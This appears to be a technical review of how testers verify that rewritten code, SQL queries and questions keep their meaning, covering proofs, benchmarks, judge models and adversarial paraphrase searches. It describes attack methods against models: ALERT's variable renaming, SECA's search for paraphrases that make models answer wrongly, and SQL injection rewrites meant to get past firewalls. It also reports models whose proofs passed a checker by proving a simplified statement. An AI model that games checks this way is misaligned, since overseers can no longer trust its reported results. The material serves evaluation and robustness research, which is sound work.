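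Language models can also rewrite code. Unlike a fixed rule, a model may make a new kind of mistake in any output, so each rewrite needs its own check. In *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification*, Poon and Miceli Barone (2026) had a small model with 7 billion parameters rewrite Haskell functions. For about half of the functions, the model had to preserve the behaviour and supply a proof, which the program Liquid Haskell checked. For the rest, it had to change the behaviour and give an input on which the two versions differed.

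Hundreds of the behaviour-changing versions passed in each round, but in most rounds fewer than ten of the equivalent ones did. Some of the rejected rewrites were probably equivalent too, because a faulty proof doesn't show that the programs differ.

Two ways of reversing a list show why the proofs are hard. Write + for joining lists. The first function, R, reverses the rest of the list and puts the first item at the end:

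- R([]) = []
- R([x] + xs) = R(xs) + [x]

The other function, G, moves items one at a time onto the front of a second list, acc, which starts empty:

- G([], acc) = acc
- G([x] + xs, acc) = G(xs, [x] + acc)

The goal is to prove that G(xs, []) = R(xs) for every finite list. A direct proof by induction gets stuck because acc stops being empty after one step. The proof works if it aims for a more general statement, G(xs, acc) = R(xs) + acc:

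- For the empty list, G([], acc) = acc = R([]) + acc.
- If the statement holds for xs, then G([x] + xs, acc) = G(xs, [x] + acc) = R(xs) + [x] + acc = R([x] + xs) + acc.

Setting acc to the empty list gives the original goal. This proof requires someone to think of the general statement, whereas a test needs only an input.

Liquid Haskell also has trouble with programs that may run forever, functions that are undefined for some inputs, and large algebraic rewrites. Poon and Miceli Barone cite 2025 work for the view that equivalence in languages such as Python and C++ can be proved only in trivial cases. The compiler proofs suggest that this view may already be out of date, and the low success rate of Poon and Miceli Barone's small model is weak evidence of what larger models can do.

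A proof checker can also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Fang and colleagues asked models to complete correctness proofs for programs that chained several functions together. For the longest chains, the proof checker accepted 19 solutions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. All 19 left out required parts of the specification and proved something about a simplified program, and a further check rejected them.

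The tester therefore has to fix the theorem in advance and prevent the model from changing it. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) did this for mathematical statements. Claude Opus 5.5 agents wrote proofs that pairs of formal statements were equivalent, and a fixed checker accepted a proof only if it ended in exactly the required statement. The checker also rejected proofs that used placeholders for missing steps or any axioms beyond three standard ones.

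### How well do language models judge equivalence without running the code?

Asking a model whether two programs are equivalent is easier than running them or writing a proof. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 78.0% overall.

| Kind of pair | Average of 17 models | Best model |
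|---|---|---|
| C programs with code removed | 47.9% | 68.8% |
| Programs for graphics processors | 52.4% | 62.3% |
| Assembly code | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Contest solutions with different algorithms | 67.3% | 84.2% |
| Contest solutions with renamed variables | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Contest solutions with both differences | 67.0% | 83.2% |

Models often called equivalent programs different when the code looked very different. On programs for graphics processors, o3-mini recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs but 90.5% of the inequivalent ones. The 90.5% probably overstates its ability to spot a faulty rewrite, because the inequivalent pairs came from unrelated programs. In one case, o3-mini correctly judged two programs equivalent, but still called them equivalent after an instruction that makes parallel threads wait for each other was deleted.

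CETBench, the benchmark from *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, is closer to a robustness test. Some of its pairs start as two identical programs, to which the researchers apply one to five rewrites. Either all the rewrites are safe or at least one is a broken version.

| Model | Broken pairs it called different | Safe pairs it called equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30.5% | 98.0% |
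| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.0% | 90.5% |

If used to check perturbations, GPT-5.1 would have accepted 7% of the broken pairs and rejected 9.5% of the safe ones. Inconsistent renaming was easy to spot. On a separate set without renaming, GPT-4o caught 75.5% of the broken pairs.

GPT-5.1 did much worse on pairs that started as two different solutions to the same contest problem, recognising about 54% as equivalent before any rewriting, compared with about 73% for GPT-4o. This may be because CETBench doesn't show the model the problem description, so the model can't know which inputs are allowed. Two correct solutions may differ on an input that the contest rules out, and a stronger model may be more likely to notice the difference.

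By 2026, the best models made few mistakes on short programs. In tests by Fang and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol judged 98.8% of single pairs of Java methods correctly, and Kimi-K3 judged 95.3% correctly. When the researchers chained ten methods together on each side of a pair, so that each method's output became the next one's input, accuracy fell to 72.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 73.3% for Kimi-K3.

Nearly all of that fall came from equivalent programs. The two models had recognised more than 97% of equivalent single pairs, but only about half of the equivalent chains. If their mistakes on each pair had been independent, they should have recognised at least 74% of the chains. Both models had to answer in one attempt without running any code, so an agent that can test the programs might do considerably better.

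A correct answer doesn't show that the model found the relevant change. Saghatchian and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and the best one judged 99.69% of pairs correctly. Mistral-Small-24B scored 94.71%, but when told that a pair was not equivalent, it identified the responsible kind of edit only 54.44% of the time. Researchers found a similar problem in models' explanations on CETBench. Some models correctly labelled a pair as different but attributed this to a harmless difference between the algorithms and missed the broken rewrite.

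Chip designers have equivalence checkers that return either a proof or a counterexample. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) reports that they use learned predictors to filter candidates before the formal check, not to replace it. Testers of code models can similarly use a model to discard obvious failures, then run tests on the rest.

### When is equal behaviour not enough?

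Names and comments don't usually affect what a program does, but programmers rely on them to understand it. Yang and colleagues distinguish a program's operational semantics, which determines how it runs, from its natural semantics, which is what a human reader understands. In one of their examples, a C function called `buffer_empty` has a parameter called `buffer`. An earlier attack, MHM, renamed the parameter `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while their own attack, ALERT, renamed it `queue`. All three versions behave identically, but `qmp_async_cmd_handler` would confuse a reader.

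ALERT uses a language model trained on code to choose new variable names. It hides the original name and has the model predict replacements. For each place where the variable occurs, it takes 60 candidates and keeps the 30 whose vectors are most similar to that of the original name.

Four people with at least four years of programming experience rated renamed variables in 100 short C snippets. They scored their agreement with the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning" from 1 to 5. ALERT averaged 3.95. MHM averaged much lower, though the paper gives its average as 2.18 in one place and 1.86 in another. When MHM chose from ALERT's list of names, its ratings were only slightly lower than ALERT's, so the improvement came mainly from the list and not from the search.

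The statement combines two questions, and a name can look natural without preserving the meaning. For example, `queue` implies that items leave in the order they arrived, but `buffer` does not. The study therefore shows that ALERT's names are more plausible than MHM's, but not that they mean the same as the originals. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) later used the same study design and found that another attack produced names about as natural as ALERT's. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) found a trade-off between how natural the names are and how effective the attack is.

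Some labels depend on more than a program's outputs. If the task is to judge whether code is readable, removing a comment or replacing clear names with `VAR_0` and `VAR_1` can change the correct answer.

Whether code is vulnerable can depend on how it uses memory. Suppose a function copies a password, uses the copy, and then overwrites it with zeros. The last step doesn't affect the output, so a rule that removes dead code may delete it. The new version returns the same results but leaves the password in memory, where an attacker might find it.

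A rewrite can also repair a vulnerability without changing the output on ordinary inputs. For example, a C function may write past the end of an array only when its input is too long, and adding a length check removes this flaw. Two of the publications that Hort and colleagues collected add input checks to functions as a semantic-preserving transformation. If such a check removes the flaw, a vulnerability detector that changes its answer from "vulnerable" to "safe" is correct.

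## How can one tell whether a rewritten database query still means the same?

Most databases use SQL, in which a query names the tables to read, the rows to keep and the columns to return. Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every database that fits the schema, which defines the tables and the rules their data must obey. Although this definition is precise, no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of queries, and some features of SQL are easy to overlook. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) cites an industrial study in which language models proposed over 3,100 rewrites of queries in real use. About a third returned different results from the originals.

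### A filter that looks always true

These two queries read a table `v` with a column `c`:

```sql
SELECT * FROM v WHERE TRUE;
SELECT * FROM v WHERE c >= c OR c < c;
```

Every number is greater than or equal to itself, so the second filter seems to keep every row. But a column can also contain NULL, which marks a missing or unknown value. Comparing NULL with anything, even with itself, gives a third truth value, "unknown". On a table with three rows, the second query returns only two of them:

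| c | c >= c | c < c | Whole filter | First query | Second query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | true | false | true | Keeps the row | Keeps the row |
| 0 | true | false | true | Keeps the row | Keeps the row |
| NULL | unknown | unknown | unknown | Keeps the row | Drops the row |

A `WHERE` filter keeps a row only if the condition is true, so an unknown condition has the same effect as a false one. The truth tables in *Logical Operators*, a page of the PostgreSQL database manual, give "unknown" for "unknown OR unknown". Modern SQL's *The Three-Valued Logic of SQL* points out that "P or not P" is therefore not always true in SQL, and that `WHERE c = NULL` never returns any rows.

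Adding `OR c IS NULL` to the second filter makes the two queries equivalent. Without that addition, they are still equivalent if the schema forbids NULL in `c`. As with `age > 17` and `age >= 18`, one can't tell from the text alone whether the original queries are equivalent.

### What counts as the same result?

SQL results can contain duplicate rows, so a tester has to decide whether duplicates matter. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* gives this pair, in which `cid` is a customer's number:

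```sql
SELECT DISTINCT name FROM Customer WHERE type = 'vip';
SELECT name FROM
  (SELECT DISTINCT cid, name FROM Customer WHERE type = 'vip') D;
```

The first query lists each name once, while the second lists a name once for every VIP customer who has it, so their results differ only if two VIP customers share a name. BIRD, a popular benchmark for systems that translate questions into SQL, ignores duplicates by default, so it would treat these queries as equivalent. Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025), in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*, warn that such a rule does not account for what the user asked for.

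Whether two queries mean the same also depends on the database system, because the SQL standard leaves many details unspecified. For example, `3 * 2 || '1'` gives "true" in MySQL, 63 in SQLite and 61 in PostgreSQL, as An and Rigger (2026) report in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*. MySQL treats `||` as "or". The other two systems use it to join pieces of text, but SQLite does this before multiplying and PostgreSQL does it afterwards.

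In another of their examples, two queries compute the average age of two people aged 20 and 21:

| System | AVG(age) | SUM(age) / COUNT(age) |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite and PostgreSQL | 20.5 | 20 |
| MySQL | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| SQL Server | 20 | 20 |

The rewrite preserves the query's meaning for this data on MySQL and SQL Server but not on SQLite or PostgreSQL. VeriEQL, a verifier that uses one fixed definition of SQL, classifies the two queries as equivalent. A formal semantics is therefore a reliable check only if it matches the system that will run the query.

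### Running, proving and searching

Testers use several checks, and a verdict of "same" is not always as reliable as a verdict of "different":

| Check | What a "same" verdict means | What a "different" verdict means |
|---|---|---|
| Run both queries on one database | The results match on that data | The results differ, though perhaps only in column order or another detail that doesn't matter |
| Prover | The queries are equivalent, if the prover has no bugs and uses the right semantics | The prover found no proof, so the queries may still be equivalent |
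| Bounded search for a counterexample | No difference exists up to the size limit | The queries differ, once a real system confirms it |
| Run both on many generated databases | No difference has turned up so far | The queries gave different results on a real system |

The first check, execution matching, is the usual one for text-to-SQL systems. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes how it can fail. A query that omits the condition `Salary > 50000` still passes if every relevant employee in the test data earns more than that. When a test database has little data, many unrelated queries match because they all return nothing. The check can also reject a correct query because its columns have different names.

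In *SpotIt*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) measured how many differences execution matching misses. They took SQL queries that ten text-to-SQL systems had written for BIRD's questions. Whenever a query returned the same result as the human-written reference on BIRD's test database, they searched for another database on which the results differed. The differences they found lowered the systems' measured accuracy by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. For the system that had ranked first, the search and a further cross-check found differences in 207 of the 1,094 queries that had passed, or 19%. The rate may differ for deliberate rewrites of one query, because in this study a person and a model had each translated the question separately.

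In a sample of 50 of these differences from the top system, the reference query was wrong in more than half of cases, the generated query was wrong in only 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. One reference query was meant to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, where `-` and `+-` both stand for normal results. It used the filter `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the filter excluded only the patients marked `-`. The reference and generated queries returned the same date of birth on the test database, which hid the mistake.

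Provers such as SQLSolver and QED translate both queries into logic and try to prove that they return the same results on every allowed database. They support only part of SQL and usually lack definitions of functions that a particular system adds. For example, if a system defines `add(x, y)` as `x + y`, a prover without that definition can't prove the two expressions equal.

A bounded search looks for a counterexample among all databases up to a certain size. Klopfenstein and colleagues extended VeriEQL and allowed up to five rows per table. Raising the limit from one row to two exposed many more differences, but going beyond three exposed few more. They also ran every counterexample on a real database system, which confirmed between 93% and 96% of them, depending on the text-to-SQL system.

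Some pairs of queries return different results only on larger databases. According to *Few Rows Tell Them Apart*, a fifth of the pairs that VeriEQL reported as "checked" in one test suite are not equivalent, and two of those differ only on databases with over a thousand rows.

For some queries, though, a bounded search can prove equivalence. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* establishes this for queries that look up and join rows by matching values, provided that no stored table contains duplicate rows. If two such queries can return different results, they do so on some database with at most 2ʷ × n rows, where n is the number of times a query refers to a table and w is the number of columns it reads that affect only how often a row appears in the result. In the VIP example, n is 1 and the only such column is `cid`, so w is 1 and the limit is two rows. Finding no difference on any database with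 up to two rows would have proved the queries equivalent.

An and Rigger's tool, SQLWitness, fills small databases with generated data and runs both queries on the real system. For whole numbers, it starts with 0, 1 and NULL, then adds each number that appears in the queries and its two neighbours. The NULL would expose the faulty filter `c >= c OR c < c`, which drops rows where `c` is NULL. For `age > 30` and `age >= 30`, the tool would try 29, 30 and 31, and a row with the value 30 would reveal the difference.

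SQLWitness took 0.12 seconds per pair of queries on average and exposed more differences than earlier tools on all six collections in the study. It can still miss a difference, and it also counts two queries as different if a system breaks a tie differently for each, even when both results are allowed.

Language models can help by proposing counterexamples. *SeQLean* (2026) describes a tool that takes a small database from a person or a model and uses the proof assistant Lean to check whether the two queries return different results on it. Because Lean checks each suggestion, a bad one wastes some time but can't produce a wrong verdict.

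### Why were all twenty bug reports false?

Equivalent queries can also be used to test a database system. If the system returns different results for two equivalent queries, it has a bug. *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (Mang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents Argus, a tool built on this idea. Argus tests a database system instead of a machine-learning model, but here too a rewrite that changes the meaning can cause a false alarm.

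Researchers had previously designed such rewrites by hand. One of them splits a query into three, which return the rows where some condition is true, false and unknown, and then combines the results. Argus uses a language model to invent new rewrites:

1. A generator writes a random query with a placeholder for one part, such as a condition or a table.
2. OpenAI's o4-mini writes new versions of the query and leaves the placeholder in place. Its prompt includes earlier versions that passed the next step and some that failed.
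3. SQLSolver tries to prove that each version is equivalent to the original, treating the placeholder as an ordinary column or table. Argus discards any version that SQLSolver can't prove equivalent.
4. Argus fills the placeholder in both queries with the same piece of SQL, which may use features that the prover doesn't support.
5. Argus runs both queries and reports a bug if the results differ.

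Two queries proved equivalent with a placeholder may differ once an expression replaces it. Some joins keep every row of one table and put NULL wherever the other table has no match. The prover treats the placeholder column as NULL in those rows. But if the placeholder stands for `IFNULL(c1, 0)`, which replaces NULL with 0, the column may contain 0 there. Argus therefore allows only expressions that return NULL when all their inputs are NULL. It also excludes random functions, and expressions such as `SUM(c1)` that return a row even when the table is empty.

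Over three months, Argus produced 41 bug reports for five widely used database systems. Developers confirmed 36 of the bugs and had fixed 27 of those by the time the study appeared. In one case, PostgreSQL returned 2 instead of NULL from a join whose condition was always false. The developers fixed this bug within a day.

Mang and colleagues then replaced the prover with GPT-5, which judged whether each pair was equivalent. They ran this version on the database system DuckDB until it had produced 20 bug reports, all of them false. Yet when they checked 20 pairs that GPT-5 had accepted, only one was not equivalent. GPT-5's errors included judging `WHERE TRUE` equivalent to `WHERE c >= c OR c < c`.

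These results are compatible because real bugs are rare. A tester may have to run thousands of queries on a mature system to find one. Suppose that 5% of the accepted pairs are not equivalent, that half of those return different results on the test data, and that one equivalent pair in 10,000 exposes a real bug. In 100,000 tests, the non-equivalent pairs would cause about 2,500 reports and real bugs about 10, so 99.6% of the reports would be false. The chance that the first 20 were all false would be about 93%. Unchecked failures are misleading for the same reason when a target model rarely makes mistakes. For at least half of the reports to be real, at most about one accepted pair in 5,000 could be non-equivalent.

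The 5% figure is very uncertain because one mistake in 20 is consistent with a true rate from well under 1% to about 25%. Argus also fills each accepted pair of templates many times, so one bad pair can cause many false reports. The 20 false reports may have come from only a few mistakes by GPT-5.

The researchers examined 20 pairs that the prover accepted, and all were equivalent. But eight of the ten rejected pairs they examined were also equivalent, compared with five of ten for GPT-5. With such small samples, this difference could easily be due to chance. The rejection figures also don't show what share of all equivalent pairs each method rejected, because they cover only rejected pairs.

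False rejects do Argus little harm, since the language model can write another version and each accepted pair yields many tests. They matter more for measuring a model's robustness to rewrites in general, because the prover will accept mostly rewrites that are easy to prove, and the model being tested may do better or worse on the rest.

Provers can also have bugs. An early version of SQLSolver "proved" that these two queries are equivalent, where both columns hold true or false:

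```sql
SELECT false FROM t1;
SELECT (c1 < c0) < (c1 = c1) FROM t1;
```

SQL treats false as less than true. If `c1` is true and `c0` is false, then `c1 < c0` is false and `c1 = c1` is true, so the second query returns true. Mang and colleagues reported ten bugs in SQLSolver and QED, and the developers quickly fixed them all. They note that researchers often validate such provers only on small benchmarks, such as a widely used one with about 200 equivalent pairs. Testing a prover on equivalent pairs can show that it fails to recognize some of them, but not that it wrongly accepts queries that differ in meaning.

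### Rewriting by pattern or by grammar

A tester has less need to check rewritten queries if the rewriting method is less likely to change their meaning. *AdvSQLi* (Qu, Ling and colleagues, 2024) compared two methods on SQL injection attacks, in which an attacker inserts SQL into a website's input. Security researchers rewrite known attacks to test whether a firewall still blocks them. A firewall's failure to block a rewritten attack matters only if the attack still works.

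The researchers compared their method with an earlier one, generating about 10,000 rewritten attack queries with each. The earlier method replaced text that matched certain patterns, and after four steps half of its queries no longer worked. If every step was equally likely to break a query, each one broke about 16% of those that still worked. The researchers' method divided each query into parts according to SQL's grammar and replaced whole parts, and all of its queries still worked.

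Text patterns cause damage because they can match part of a longer word. A rule that replaces `or` also changes the keyword `order`. Following the grammar prevents this but doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. For example, replacing `TRUE` with `c >= c OR c < c` is grammatically correct but drops rows. The perfect score therefore also depends on the replacement rules that Qu and colleagues chose. Their standard was that an attack still did what it was meant to do, which is narrower than returning the same result on every database.

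### When the query is in ordinary language

People also query databases and search engines in ordinary language. No schema or prover defines the right result for such a query, so the only standard is what the user wanted.

Renggli and colleagues consider the question "What is the first name of the oldest person?" One SQL translation returns everyone with the highest age, while another sorts people by age and returns the first. The results differ if several people share the highest age. The question assumes that only one person is the oldest, and its wording doesn't show what the user would want if that were false. A tester who changes it to "Who are the oldest people?" may have changed what the user meant. For "What ages do people have?", the study lists six translations, which differ in whether they repeat ages, include NULL or count the people of each age.

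Zeng and colleagues also judge SQL by the user's intent. They call two queries weakly equivalent if they will probably return the same results on the data used in practice, or if trivial edits would make them equivalent under the user's intent. They argue that in business software, rejecting a useful query can do more harm than accepting one with a minor flaw. For a robustness test, the stricter standard seems safer, because wrongly accepted rewrites cause false alarms.

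### Search requests checked by hand

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators* (Penha, Câmara and Hauff, 2021) examined search requests that crowd workers wrote after reading a short description of what someone wanted to know. The workers produced an average of about 58 different requests for each description. The researchers labelled several hundred pairs of requests written for the same description, and 43% of the differences they found changed the meaning. For example, one worker wrote "what types of spiders can bite you while gardening" and another wrote "signs of spider bite". A tester therefore can't assume that requests written for the same need are paraphrases.

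The differences were hard to label. On 25 pairs that all three researchers labelled, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.42. They disagreed most about whether a change was a paraphrase or a switch between keywords and a full question. Both kinds of change counted as preserving meaning, so the researchers may have agreed more on whether the meaning had changed.

The researchers then used ten automatic methods to vary 243 requests from two test collections, TREC-DL-2019 and ANTIQUE. They judged the results of six methods by hand:

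| Method | Valid variations, TREC-DL-2019 | Valid variations, ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|
| Remove common words such as "the" | 86.0% | 99.5% |
| Shorten to keywords with a trained model | 81.4% | 68.0% |
| Swap in a word with a similar vector | 62.8% | 62.0% |
| Paraphrase with a trained model | 60.5% | 52.5% |
| Translate into German and back | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Swap in a WordNet synonym | 37.2% | 35.5% |

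The four paraphrasing methods, in the last four rows, produced valid variations only 36% to 63% of the time. One word swap turned "what is dark energy" into "what is blackness energy". The model that shortened requests cut "if i had a bad breath what should i do" to "if i had a". Some invalid variations kept the meaning, because the researchers also rejected exact copies of the original, which the paraphrasing model and the translation method sometimes produced.

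The other four methods introduced typos or swapped two words. The researchers did not read this output and counted every rewrite that differed from the original as valid, so the 100% score for swapping words is an assumption. Swapping "paris" and "london" in "trains from paris to london", for example, would reverse the journey.

Penha and colleagues removed the invalid variations, then tested seven ranking methods on the rest. A standard score for the quality of the top ten results fell by about 20% on average, which is better evidence of fragility than a test with unchecked variations would provide. The models date from 2021 or earlier, so the size of the drop may not apply to current search systems.

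### Questions put to a database

A question in a text-to-SQL benchmark comes with a reference query, which gives the tester something more definite to work from. In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (2025), a model writes new questions from the reference query and the schema, and these are then compared with the original question. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes this comparison as a similarity check on all the questions and a human review of a sample. It reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on the new questions.

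Some of that drop may come from the questions. Similarity scores often don't reflect small changes, such as "over 30" becoming "at least 30". The reference query may also be wrong, as it was in many of the cases that Klopfenstein and colleagues examined. A new question that accurately describes the faulty protein filter would cover patients with any result except `-`, which differs from the original question. Reviewers therefore need to compare each new question with the original one as well as with the SQL.

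*SQLStructEval* (2026) gives reviewers a more detailed standard. Its researchers checked paraphrases by hand and excluded any that changed:

- the columns to return, or the tables and columns that the question refers to;
- what to count, add up or average;
- a condition or comparison;
- the order or number of results.

They also excluded paraphrases that added a condition, left out a necessary one or made the question ambiguous. A reviewer can use this list to check each part of the SQL query in turn, instead of judging whether two questions seem alike.

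*SPENCE* (2026) tested whether text-to-SQL models did worse as the grammatical structure of a paraphrase moved further from the original. The comparison would be misleading if the most distant paraphrases also changed the meaning more often, so the researchers asked annotators to label pairs as equivalent, partially equivalent or not equivalent. The annotators were not told how distant each paraphrase was, because knowing might have led them to expect the distant ones to be worse. The researchers concluded that changes in meaning did not explain the fall in accuracy, but the study was small and did not measure how well the annotators agreed.

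## Can a language model replace the human judge?

People can't read every candidate in a search, and similarity scores miss small changes in meaning. Many testers therefore use a judge model, a language model that reads two inputs and decides whether they mean the same thing. A test or a proof can expose the judge's mistakes on programs and SQL queries, as happened when GPT-5 judged SQL pairs, but for questions in ordinary language, testers can only compare the model's judgments with people's.

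### How does SECA search for a paraphrase?

*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model in a search for paraphrases that make a language model answer wrongly and justify its answer with false claims. One question is "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?", with the options 4, 8, 12 and 24. The target model correctly chose 12. When the question became "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?", the model chose 8 and gave a faulty calculation to support it. The search needs a judge to distinguish this paraphrase from a change such as 24 = 3p, which could also produce the answer 8 but would make that answer correct.

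The problem is to

maximise log P(y* | x), subject to SE(x, x₀) = 1 and x ∈ X.

Here x₀ is the original question, x is a rewritten one, and y* is the wrong option with the highest probability under the target model. P(y* | x) is the probability the target model assigns to y* given x. SE(x, x₀) is 1 if the judge model classifies the two questions as equivalent and 0 otherwise. X is the set of questions generated by another model, the proposer. Liang and colleagues assume that all these questions are coherent English.

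The judge plays the role that the limit ε plays for images, but no clipping step can turn a rejected question into an acceptable one. The search therefore generates many paraphrases and keeps the best:

1. The proposer, GPT-4.1-Nano, writes three paraphrases of each question on a shortlist of three. At the start, the shortlist is three copies of the original.
2. The target model reads each paraphrase, and the search keeps those that make the wrong answer more likely than the best question so far does.
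3. The judge, GPT-4.1-Mini, compares each of these with the original question, and the search discards any that the judge rejects.
4. The three questions that make the wrong answer most likely, old or new, become the next shortlist.

The search runs for at most 30 rounds, or 270 paraphrases. Step 3 always compares a paraphrase with the original, so small differences can't add up unnoticed across rounds, provided the judge is reliable.

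The judge's instructions include the correct answer to the original question. They tell it to accept a paraphrase only if all five of these conditions hold:

- each question entails the other;
- the new question adds no information beyond the original and the answer options;
- the new question leaves out no key information;
- the new question preserves the original meaning;
- both questions have the same correct answer.

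Questions are neither true nor false, so the judge has to interpret the first condition loosely, perhaps to mean that any full answer to one question also answers the other. All the conditions concern meaning except the last, which concerns the label.

Liang and colleagues used 347 multiple-choice questions for which all seven of their target models ranked the correct answer first. They gave each target model up to 30 tries at each question. An attack succeeded if, on any try, the model chose a wrong option and GPT-4.1 classified its explanation as false or unfaithful to the question. The table gives the success rates for three of the models on a subset of the questions.

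| Target model | Original questions | SECA's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

### Where does an error rate of zero come from?

Liang and colleagues report an average equivalence error of 0.00 for all three models. They define the error for a question as |SE(x, x₀) − 1|, which is 0 if the judge accepts the question and 1 if it rejects it. But the same judge had already filtered the search, so a question it rejected could not become the final output. The error would be about zero however bad the judge was, even if it accepted every question.

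The same measure is more informative for GCG, a rival method that inserts nonsensical strings, because the judge had not filtered GCG's output. GCG's error was at least 0.96. The paper's coherence measure also avoids the circularity because it comes from a separate model, GPT-2.

Liang and colleagues did compare the judge with two human annotators, who had studied science or engineering and could look things up online. The judge's precision, the share of the pairs it accepted that the annotator also accepted, was 0.774 for one annotator and 0.677 for the other. Its recall, the share of the annotator's accepted pairs that the judge also accepted, was 1.0 for both. All the published rates fit a sample of 52 pairs:

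| Verdict | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and annotator both accept | 24 | 21 |
| Only the judge accepts | 7 | 10 |
| Only the annotator accepts | 0 | 0 |
| Both reject | 21 | 21 |

The annotators rejected 23% and 32% of the 31 pairs that the judge had accepted. With so few pairs, the true rejection rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 50%.

Liang and colleagues describe this as reasonably strong agreement and conclude that it supports using the judge. The judge seems useful as a first filter, since it never rejected a pair that either annotator accepted. But the comparison contradicts the error of 0.00, which would have been 0.23 or 0.32 if the annotators had computed it on the accepted pairs.

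The error may be higher still for SECA's final questions. The judge had accepted all of those but rejected 21 pairs in the sample, so the sample must include other questions. The search also selects questions that make the wrong answer most likely, and changing a question's meaning can make that answer more likely.

If 32% of the reported successes were invalid, the success rate for Qwen-2.5-7B would fall from 36.9% to 25%, still well above the 10.2% for the original questions. The rate for Llama-3-8B would fall from 81.2% to 55%, below the 63.5% for the original questions. This calculation is harsh, because a model can give a false explanation even when the question has changed, and some of these questions would have fooled the model in their original form. Still, the result for Qwen looks much more reliable than the one for Llama.

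Some of SECA's paraphrases show why people might disagree with the judge. One search started from "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" and later produced "Which ancient plant is recognized as the primary ancestor of modern corn?" The two questions may well have the same answer, but the paraphrase replaces "wild" with "ancient", and maize's wild ancestor, teosinte, still grows today. A strict reader would reject this paraphrase under the judge's own conditions.

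### What does kappa leave out?

SECA's judge and annotator A agreed on 45 of the 52 sampled pairs, or 86.5%. The judge accepted 60% of the pairs and annotator A accepted 46%, so independent verdicts at those rates would agree about 49% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.865 − 0.493) / (1 − 0.493), or 0.73. For annotator B, kappa is 0.63.

Kappa doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. Suppose SECA's judge had wrongly rejected seven pairs instead of wrongly accepting seven. Its kappa with annotator A would be almost the same, at 0.72, but every pair it accepted would be sound. That judge would be much better for a search, because a false reject usually loses only one candidate, while a false accept can become a false alarm.

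*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) tested models that answer questions from a document. Its attacks reworded the question and left the document unchanged. On a dataset whose documents contradict common knowledge, a version of SECA's search made GPT-5-mini give unfaithful answers to 70% of the questions it had first answered faithfully. One model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, judged both whether a reworded question was equivalent to the original and whether an answer was faithful to the document.

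Two people applied the judge's criteria to a random sample of 150 examples. Their results for equivalence were:

| Comparison | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and annotator 1 | 0.680 | 0.815 | 0.880 |
| Judge and annotator 2 | 0.639 | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | 0.634 | – | – |

The language model agreed with each of the two people slightly more than they agreed with each other. This suggests that a third person might not have agreed with them any better than the model did, but it doesn't show that the model's judgments were right.

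A judge model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make errors that are harder to correct. Suppose that 50 of 100 pairs are equivalent. Two people each misjudge ten different pairs, five in each direction, so they agree on 80 pairs, with a kappa of 0.60. A judge model wrongly accepts ten other pairs, and its agreement and kappa with each person are the same. If a third person's mistakes also fell on different pairs, a majority vote of the three people would get every pair right. The model would probably accept the same ten bad pairs on every run, and a search could find more like them.

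Sharma and colleagues' published examples include rewrites that a person might well reject:

- The question "Who are the competitors of Hercules Capital?" became "Which companies compete with Hercules Capital and belong to the same industry?" The quoted part of the document lists kinds of competitor, such as venture debt funds, but names no companies. The target model replied that it was unable to answer, which may be the right response to the new question.
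- A question about "the total number of shares" became one about "the total number per share", which makes little sense.
- A question asking for the best description of a disease in Tasmanian devils became one asking for the biological classification of an organism.

Other examples look sound. GPT-5-nano listed five subsidiaries of a banking company when the question began "List all the subsidiaries", but only three when asked "what are its subsidiary companies?" The precision figures come from a random sample, so they don't show what share of the successful attacks resemble this one.

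### Can edit distance keep a judge honest?

A judge model can score well because the rewrites are trivial. If an edit only adds a space, "same meaning" is the right verdict, but that verdict is little evidence of how the judge would handle a real paraphrase. *perturber*, a service released in October 2026 with 68 kinds of edit, therefore reports edit distance, a measure of how much of the text changed, alongside the judge's verdicts.

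The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 313 pairs made from only six inputs:

| Type of edit | Share judged to have the same meaning |
|---|---|
| Layout, padding, and equivalent forms such as date styles | 100% |
| Typos, synonyms and other word-level edits | 74% |
| Average for all edits meant to preserve meaning | 67% |
| Average for edits meant to change the content | 15% |

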